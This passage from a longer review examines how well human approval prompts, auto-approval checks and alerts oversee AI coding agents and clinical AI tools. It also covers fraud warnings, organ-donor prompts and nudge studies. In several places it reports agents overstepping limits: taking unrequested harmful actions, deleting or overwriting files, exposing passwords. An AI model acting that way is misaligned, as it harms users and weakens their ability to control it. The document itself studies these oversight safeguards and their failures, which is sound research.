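A more serious limit is that Anthropic was about to change the tool's default setting and published the study to justify the change. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, and some may have correctly assumed that nothing in a test environment could be harmed. People protecting their own projects might read more carefully, though deadlines might also rush them. But even if people were four times as careful with their own work, they would stop about 54 percent of the commands, well short of 89 percent.

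The comparison also leaves out how often the testers and auto mode refused harmless commands. In its earlier report, Anthropic gave a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent for auto mode's check, based on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The same version of the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company has since strengthened the check.

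Auto mode also did better in records from real work. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

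In a blog post the day after the announcement, software developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he noted that auto mode would still have allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

An agent that stops less often for approval also does more, so it has more chances to do harm. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more changes to their software. In the tester study, people missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11 percent. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for as many to get through as under human review, so 25 percent more work would not cancel the benefit.

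### A new default and a one-time prompt

Anthropic used a nudge to introduce auto mode. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default. Users who had already chosen a different default could get a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. This is close to a confirmation nudge, but Anthropic announced no similar prompt asking people already in auto mode whether they wanted to leave it. For large organisations, auto mode stayed off at first unless someone turned it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

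The change does fairly well by most of the tests from the ethical theories. Anthropic explained the change's purpose and published its evidence, and users can change modes with a keystroke. The one-time prompt is harder to defend than the default because it targets users who have already made a choice, while the default mostly affects those who haven't. Auto mode is also most doubtful, by Anthropic's own earlier account, for people who review every action carefully, and users who deliberately chose manual approval are more likely than most to be among them.

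Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems already in use. Someone who started in auto mode because it was the default has to know this and remember to switch.

### What programmers say they check

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Of these, 61 percent also said they often approve at least one kind of action without looking closely, such as letting the agent access the internet or run a destructive command. Among the other developers, 67 percent said the same, but the difference could be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't replace reading the prompts, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

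Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful about approvals. Of these developers, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and click through more prompts. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval for six of the seven kinds of action.

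The reasons developers gave most often for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command. This may help explain why users reject so many plans and so few commands, since a plan shows whether the agent has understood the task.

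Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users still supervised the agent, but they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when it went wrong.

Users may monitor an agent and still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, so a count of their checks would have made them look diligent, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others.

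Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after getting similar requests again and again, "I stopped caring". Another thought reviewing everything defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

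Around 77 percent of respondents said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. The planted command in Anthropic's study was dangerous and out of place, yet 86 percent of testers approved it. The studies had different participants, but part of the gap is probably because people overestimate how much they notice.

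Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Some software learns from past clicks which actions to allow without asking. If people clicked "yes" because they were tired or running late, such software would keep allowing those actions afterward. Refusals are also ambiguous, because someone who says no may object to one command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to let users say which.

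### Showing what an action would do

Research on older software gives some reason to think that better prompts could help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Few phone users paid attention to or understood the permissions that apps requested during installation, and people habitually accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. But a large field study of browser security warnings in 2013 found that a warning's effect depended strongly on its design.

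Hossain and colleagues think the usual permission prompt shows too little. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has built the file from the raw invoice rows. Even a careful reader couldn't tell this from the request alone.

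They tested four screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
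| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's original instruction, showed the exact action the agent was about to take, and connected the two in a short statement: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The screen didn't indicate whether this broke the rule, and users could open the log entries behind the statement.

Nearly three-quarters of the improvement over the plain prompt came from adding facts, and the rest from arranging them. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the screen that stated the consequence than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The arrangement may therefore have made no difference to safety, though it saved about five seconds per decision. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps,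 people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

In everyday use, far fewer than half of an agent's requests would be unsafe. Suppose 10 in 1,000 are, and people behave as they did in the experiment. They would approve between five and six of the unsafe requests with the plain prompt, and between two and three with the consequence screen. But with the consequence screen they would also refuse about 140 legitimate requests instead of about 83, and spend nearly five more hours answering. People who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer legitimate requests and read faster, but they would also approve more of the unsafe ones. A screen like this makes more sense for the few actions that could do real damage than for every command.

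The consequence statement also has to be accurate. It comes from software that tracks the source of each file's contents, and in a separate test this software detected 89 percent of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong statement could mislead people, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers would catch one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that clearer displays of an agent's work raised false confidence.

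When Hossain and colleagues let the same software block actions by itself, one agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. They suggest letting the software handle clear cases and asking a person when it lacks the information to decide, with a prompt that states what is missing. This would also reduce the number of prompts.

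### Rules written in advance

Another way to ask less often is to let users decide once. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet or reading private messages.

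One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Result | Asked about every action | AI model screened actions | User wrote rules |
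|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about them | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between them and the group that approved each action individually was still significant, but the difference between them and the AI-screened group no longer was. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the results were similar without them.

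The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When prompted, participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

It is less clear why the rules group approved more than the others did when they saw the same prompt. Selection explains part of it, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which left the more permissive participants to answer them. But the rules group also let more actions through overall, even counting those that "never" blocked automatically. Writing rules may have worked like a reassuring notice, making people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's experiment can't confirm this. Participants in all three groups reported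 feeling in control, including those whose choices protected them least.

Users may welcome an action they didn't request. All 31 people in the rules group who saw the assistant's offer to phone the airport and confirm a flight accepted it, and some of those who approved $12 travel insurance may have been glad of the suggestion. Approvals that contradict participants' earlier answers are a better sign of trouble. Before the day began, Yan asked participants about examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" to an example but later set the rule to "ask" and got a prompt about a matching action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases, which was inconsistent with their earlier answers, though a concrete request can also give people a good reason to change their minds.

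Yan suggests showing people examples of the prompts they would get, and an estimate of how many, before they choose "ask". Software could also propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person while still asking about everyone else. The experiment's categories were broad, so choosing "never" for spending money would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. Broad categories don't explain the choices about private information, where "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask", perhaps because they couldn't know what would come up that day.

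### When to ask during a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of confirmation prompts as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use agents. Most dealt with mistakes by checking the result, searching the agent's steps for the first error, telling the agent how to fix it, and then waiting while it redid the work from there.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a ten-step task, and each step takes 20 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. If the user also checks after step 5, it has to redo only four, which saves 100 seconds minus the time the extra check took. But if the mistake comes at step 9, the check after step 5 is too early to catch it and saves no time.

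The model uses probabilities because nobody knows in advance where an error will fall. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, an agent gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *pⁿ*. In the experiment's shopping task, *p* was 0.875 and *n* was 8, so the agent would finish without an error only about a third of the time. For each possible gap between checks, the model adds the time a check takes to the expected time spent finding an error and redoing the work, given the chance of an error at each step. It then works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time. The model places more checks when the agent is unreliable or its steps are slow, and fewer when the checks are slow.

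Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with checks along the way and 265 seconds with a check only at the end, a saving of 13.5 percent. The saving was about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent longer. Thirty-nine participants preferred checking along the way.

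The advantage for early errors is a reason to focus effort on the start of a task, when a misunderstanding can still spoil everything that follows. When users approve a plan, they make that effort before the agent has done any work. Checks along the way can also be easier to answer than checks at the end. Participants spent 38 percent less time on each one because they had to consider only the steps since the previous check.

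The model includes only time. It also assumes the agent can redo whatever went wrong, but a sent email can't be taken back. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Errors were also unusually common in the experiment, appearing in six of the seven tasks each person supervised.

### When approval fails

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrations or weaknesses. Agents overwrote work, deleted personal documents and exposed passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the harm could not be undone.

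Weak user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt hadn't included enough information for the user to judge the request (a few reports involved both). A prompt typically shows the command but not which files it will change. A short command that starts a script can look routine even to an expert, because the command doesn't show what the script does.

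These reports are better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often approval fails. People post about lost files and rarely about a prompt that saved them, and nobody knows how many sessions ended well. The reports also don't show that prompts would have prevented the 80 cases that had none, since the testers in Anthropic's study seldom refused a dangerous command. They do show two separate problems, because a clearer prompt can help someone who reads it but not someone who has switched prompts off.

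Zhong and colleagues propose relying less on approval and more on undo, which web designers recommended long before AI agents existed. Their system holds an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them because they stayed in the temporary area. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

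The system still prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files, because a password leak can't be undone. The user sees fewer prompts as a result, and they name a file instead of a command. The user also has to review the remaining changes at the end of a session. Much depends on that single review, and 55 percent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed already found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files.

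## Trials where health, money or organ donation is at stake

In some clinics, an AI now checks a clinician's plan before the patient leaves. This reverses the roles in a coding agent's permission prompt, where a person checks the AI's plan. Researchers have tested such clinical systems on thousands of real patients, and in one trial they phoned the patients two weeks later to find out whether the treatment had worked.

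### An AI that questions the treatment plan

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. In January 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of its officers a tool called AI Consult, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When an officer finishes an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the tool sends the record without the patient's name to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's response appears as one of three signals:

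- Green: a check mark, meaning that the model has no concerns.
- Yellow: a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red: a pop-up about a serious problem, which the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert works much like a confirmation prompt, since the officer can acknowledge it and leave the plan unchanged. It also gives a reason, which a bare "Are you sure?" does not. The green check mark is a reassuring notice.

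OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinical officer who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed a low haemoglobin level and unusually small red cells. The AI tool flagged that the plan didn't address the anaemia, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

The timing of the check mattered a great deal. An earlier version of the tool ran only when officers clicked a button, which they did in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. The green check mark also helped, because without it officers waited in case an alert was coming.

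Penda wanted to interrupt officers only for serious problems, but these were common. The tool also ran silently for officers without access to it, and its first response on at least one part of the record was red in 45 to 50 percent of their visits.

### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. They asked 108 physicians, who weren't told about the tool, to look for errors in a random sample of 5,666 records. The table shows results from March and April 2025, after officers had spent a month getting used to the tool. The error rates are estimates based on the published reductions.

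| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The alerts did much less during the first month. Officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about as often as officers who couldn't see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could be due to chance. Penda then began coaching the officers, told each one how they ranked against their colleagues, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent, while it stayed near 40 percent in the other group.

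Penda had also fixed faults in the software, such as slow responses, so the improvement can't all be attributed to coaching. But a clinic that bought the tool and didn't coach its staff might get results closer to those of the first month, because the better results in March and April came partly from having a manager who could see which alerts each officer had ignored.

Officers with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts over time. The share of visits that started with one fell from 45 to 35 percent, while it hardly changed in the other group. Korom and colleagues think the officers were learning to avoid common mistakes, which would make AI Consult partly a boost. The officers could also have been learning to write records that didn't trigger alerts, and Penda didn't switch the tool off to test whether the improvement would last without it.

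The same ambiguity affects the main results, because the physicians judged written records and the tool prompted officers to write more. By the end of the study, a typical clinical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If an officer always checks a child's ears but records it only after an alert, the record improves without any change in care. Fuller notes are most plausible as an explanation for the history and examination, where the reduction in errors was largest. They are a weaker explanation for prescriptions, because a wrong prescription is an error however fully the officer describes it.

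The physicians found an error in 68 percent of cases where the tool's last signal about a treatment was red, 54 percent where it was yellow and 34 percent where it was green. The colours were informative, but an officer who took the green check mark to mean that the treatment was right would have been mistaken about a third of the time, at least by these physicians' strict standards.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had no answer from about 60 percent of patients. The figures on seeking care elsewhere are also hard to interpret. Eight percent of patients who had received inappropriate medicines did so, compared with 12 percent of those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps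 because the first group had got the medicines they wanted.

Penda reviewed the cases of two patients who died and judged both deaths potentially preventable. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose record had triggered several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. This happened in the first weeks, when red alerts didn't always appear, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain in the group without the tool. The software had flagged that the heart and lungs needed closer examination, but it didn't show the officer the alert. Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved either patient. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also funded the study and employed several of its authors.

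### The trial that followed patients for two weeks

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a larger trial that measured patients' health at all 16 Penda clinics and began four days after the first study ended. In this cluster-randomized trial, the researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to AI Consult and 51 to the usual software, so each patient's group depended on which officer treated them. They enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

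The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as failures. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which officers had the tool.

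Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it. The 95 percent interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds to an 8 percent increase.

Patients in the AI group did slightly worse than the control group in the raw figures but better in the adjusted ones, most likely because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 percent of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that supplied more of the AI group, regardless of who treated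 the patient, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both together | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

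At each clinic, the AI reduces failures by a quarter. But the combined figures favour the group without it, because most of that group's patients went to the clinic where failure was rare. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. In the real trial, differences between officers may also have contributed to the reversal, since the adjustment gives less weight to one officer who saw many patients with bad outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

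The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one, and it was also the main analysis. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

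The control group may also have benefited from the tool. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas. Because the trial started so soon after the earlier study, some control officers had probably used AI Consult before, unless Penda kept each officer in the same group for both studies. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

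The written records improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes had about 70 percent higher odds of a better rating when officers had the tool. But the tool made no clear difference to how often officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

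Agweyu and colleagues also examined 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 92 percent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4 percent of cases. If it approved of all 195 cases in which the officer followed the advice fully, it approved of only 89 of the other 805, so it usually thought officers were wrong to follow good advice only partly.

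This could partly explain why better alerts didn't produce clearly healthier patients. An officer might correct a diagnosis after an alert but leave the prescription alone. But the panel read the records afterwards, and the officer may have known that the patient couldn't afford a test or had already tried the medicine.

The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, emphasises the ratings, although the trial mainly tested whether treatment would fail less often. According to the announcement, the findings may not carry over to richer countries, where standards of care are already high. Penda's standards may also be high, since it regularly audits its officers' work, so the tool might help more in clinics that don't.

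### A second opinion in Nigeria

Reviewers who read a record can't tell what the clinician failed to notice or write down. A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, got around this by having a second clinician examine every patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) report it in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* It covered 660 visits and worked as follows:

1. A community health worker with three years of training examined the patient and drafted a plan.
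2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician later graded the worker's two plans without knowing which one came after the AI's comments.

In response to the AI's comments, the workers changed their prescriptions in 54 percent of visits, their diagnoses in 41 percent and their choice of tests in 33 percent. After 95 percent of visits, they said the AI had helped them provide better care.

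The physicians mostly disagreed. They found at least one error in 64 percent of the original plans, and the revised plans were not significantly better. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from about 38 percent, and the share that lacked care instructions fell by 2.2 points, from about 41 percent. Tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The AI may have prevented a few of the most harmful plans, but this result could be due to chance.

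Academic physicians who only read the records were more impressed by the AI's comments. Abaluck and colleagues gave them 59 cases, chosen because the clinic's physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or the revision as a big change. According to the academics, the comments reduced the share of plans with an error from 63 to 48 percent. The physicians who had met the patients saw almost no change, from 93 to 90 percent. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI had recommended more care. The academics had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term risks, but the clinic's physicians may have known that some patients had come about something else and wouldn't keep taking the pills.

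Both Kenyan studies measured the quality of care by having physicians read patient records, the method that gave the more favourable result in Nigeria. This makes the records weaker evidence that Kenyan patients got better care. Their care may still have improved, because the tools, prompts and staff were different from those in Nigeria.

Abaluck and colleagues also looked at which of the AI's suggestions the workers followed. The AI made 3.8 suggestions per patient, and another model, GPT-5, classified each one by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. About 53 percent would have brought it closer, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The published averages imply that workers followed about 37 percent of the suggestions in the first group and 34 percent of those in the second, which is barely better than choosing at random.

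The workers did better with prescriptions, following about 52 percent of the helpful suggestions and 35 percent of the unhelpful ones. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48 and 45 percent. Workers may know more about medicines than about when a test is worthwhile. Penda's rule that the clinician makes the final decision protects patients only if the clinician can recognise bad advice, which these workers often couldn't do.

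Workers also reported an error by the AI in only 0.5 percent of visits, yet more than half of them said at the end of the study that it had made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that workers reported so few because each report required a written explanation. A company that judged its AI by such reports would conclude that it rarely made errors.

The patients in the study were real, but the workers knew that nobody would carry out their plans, a weakness the Kenyan studies don't have. The workers therefore had less reason to think hard about each suggestion. They also said they would normally have referred 77 percent of these patients to a physician.

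### How often clinicians override older alerts

Long before language models, hospitals used automatic alerts based on fixed rules, mostly to warn about allergies, doses and combinations of medicines. Clinicians dismiss most of them. At two Saudi hospitals, they overrode 95 percent of 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for 38 percent, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Some overrides are justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, found that 68 percent of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate, but *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that only 29 percent were appropriate for alerts about medicines that can harm the kidneys. The quality of the alerts varies just as much. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’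 Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts of types that physicians often overrode and considered 7 percent of them clinically relevant. More than half of the physicians surveyed for *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. When their hospital removed about 13,000 minor alerts a month, prescribing didn't change significantly. Penda's officers acted at least partly on 77 percent of the red alerts that the panel reviewed, though they were using a new tool with more relevant alerts and had been coached to respond to them.

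### Warnings before a suspicious payment

Banks face a similar problem when a fraudster persuades a customer to send money. The customer authorises the payment, so the bank's last chance to prevent the loss is often a warning before the money leaves. In Britain, this type of fraud costs victims about half a billion pounds a year.

Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested such warnings in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*. Nearly 9,000 British adults used a simulated banking app to make three payments: for a new kitchen invoice, a laptop from an online seller and a tax bill. One of the three was a scam with visible warning signs, such as a suspicious request or account. Participants earned money for making the legitimate payments and avoiding the fraudulent one.

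The control group saw warnings like those banks already used. Adding messages about how much money the customer could lose and what other people do reduced the share who fell for the scam by 18 percent. The most effective design made two other changes. It showed warnings mainly when an algorithm classified the payment as risky, and it added prominent buttons to cancel the payment or save it for later. People who saw this version were 81 percent less likely to fall for the scam.

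When the scam was the third payment instead of the first, the messages no longer made a significant difference, but the version with buttons still worked. Akesson and colleagues suggest that a clear way out helps customers who already distrust the other person but don't know how to stop, and that a delay stops the fraudster from using time pressure. "Save for later" is therefore a useful addition to a confirmation prompt. A customer under pressure may find it easier to postpone a payment than to decide that a seemingly helpful stranger is a fraudster.

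The 81 percent is probably much higher than a bank could achieve. One payment in three was a scam, and participants knew they would be paid for spotting it. They also had no fraudster on the phone telling them to ignore the warning. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, interviewed 17 young people in China who had been defrauded online. Some had become suspicious but kept paying because they had already lost a lot and needed to believe they would get it back.

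Wen and colleagues worked with the Chinese payments company Ant Group and used the interviews to redesign its pop-up payment warnings. They report that in a test on real transactions, the new warnings led more people to stop and avoid losing money. Such a test measures financial losses more directly than any simulation, but the company that shows the warnings also took part in the research.

Banks' own figures are harder to interpret. According to Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments*, in two months National Australia Bank customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after receiving alerts. Some of those payments were probably legitimate, some customers may have paid another way, and others would have changed their minds without an alert. To estimate the money saved, the bank would need to withhold the alert from a random group, which it might be reluctant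 to do when it suspects a crime.

Akesson and colleagues think a live trial could need many millions of payments, even with a control group, because fraud is so rare. Large payment companies have that many, and *How to Combat Cyber Scams?* (2023) is the registration of a randomized trial on a major Chinese platform. Banks find it easier to test messages about common events. In an experiment described in BusinessThink's *How a bank text message reduces high-cost credit card transactions*, an Australian bank followed 325,195 credit card accounts and notified some customers immediately after each high-cost transaction. The bank's records showed every later transaction, so it could measure the result without having to detect fraud.

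In these studies, software at most selected which payments to flag. It didn't discuss them with customers, as a chatbot could. A conversation might help someone under a fraudster's influence, but it would also get customers used to chatbot conversations about payments, which fraudsters could imitate.

### Asking again about organ donation

In much of the United States, people decide whether to become organ donors while renewing a driving licence, and those who don't sign up may not be asked again for years. *Don't Take "No" for an Answer* (2014), by the economists Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth, describes an experiment on what happens when people are asked again. The experiment didn't involve AI, and participants could change their real status on the donor register.

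Inviting people to reconsider increased organ donor registrations. The experiment found no increase from requiring a yes-or-no answer instead of letting people tick a box only if they wanted to join, though many reformers had hoped for one. When California made this change, registrations fell.

Forcing people to answer can also do harm later. Kessler and Roth found that people were more willing to donate a dead relative's organs if the relative had never signed up than if the relative had answered "no". When a prompt requires an answer, some people who would otherwise have left no record say "no", and their families then respect that refusal.

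The case for asking again is stronger for organ donor registration than for a yearly subscription. People's circumstances and opinions change, the person asking usually gains nothing, and a donor can leave the register. But few people die in circumstances that allow donation, so even a successful prompt may take decades to lead to many donations, and an experiment that counts registrations can't measure the lives saved.

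### Defaults in decisions about dying

An advance directive is a document in which people state what care they want if they become too ill to speak for themselves. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested whether a pre-ticked option affects that choice in *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013), again without AI. They randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients a form with comfort-oriented care already ticked, one with life-extending care ticked, or one with nothing ticked.

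| Form | Chose comfort-oriented care |
|---|---|
| Comfort-oriented care already ticked | 77% |
| Nothing ticked | 61% |
| Life-extending care already ticked | 43% |

The choice of form therefore changed the answers of about a third of patients. Halpern and colleagues then told the patients about the defaults and let them revise their directives for end-of-life care, but hardly anyone did. Explaining a default had also barely changed who took whipped cream on their hot chocolate in the earlier study, where much less was at stake.

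Patients may have been content with either answer, in which case the default did them little harm. But Halpern and colleagues suggest that many patients don't have deep-seated preferences about such care, so they may have formed a preference on the spot, as Mrkva and colleagues think unsure people often do. If so, asking patients to confirm their choice afterwards won't reveal whether the form misled them, because they have no earlier preference to compare it with. Talking with a doctor before seeing any ticked boxes would be a better safeguard.

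In a larger randomized trial that Halpern's group published in 2020, changing the default in the directive had no significant effect on the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital. Doctors and families make many decisions after a patient signs the directive, and for some patients it never applies because they recover or die suddenly.

### How large the effects of nudges are

The best-known estimate of the average effect of nudges is probably far too high. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

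Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with impressive results are more likely to be published. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, using a method that corrects for this bias. They estimated an effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. In the same example, an effect of 0.04 would raise the share from 50 percent to just under 52.

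The title is easy to misread. An average effect near zero can include many nudges that do nothing and some that work well, and the directive experiment is hard to explain if defaults have no effect. Corrections for publication bias also depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. Still, the real effect of a new nudge is probably smaller than a single published study reports.

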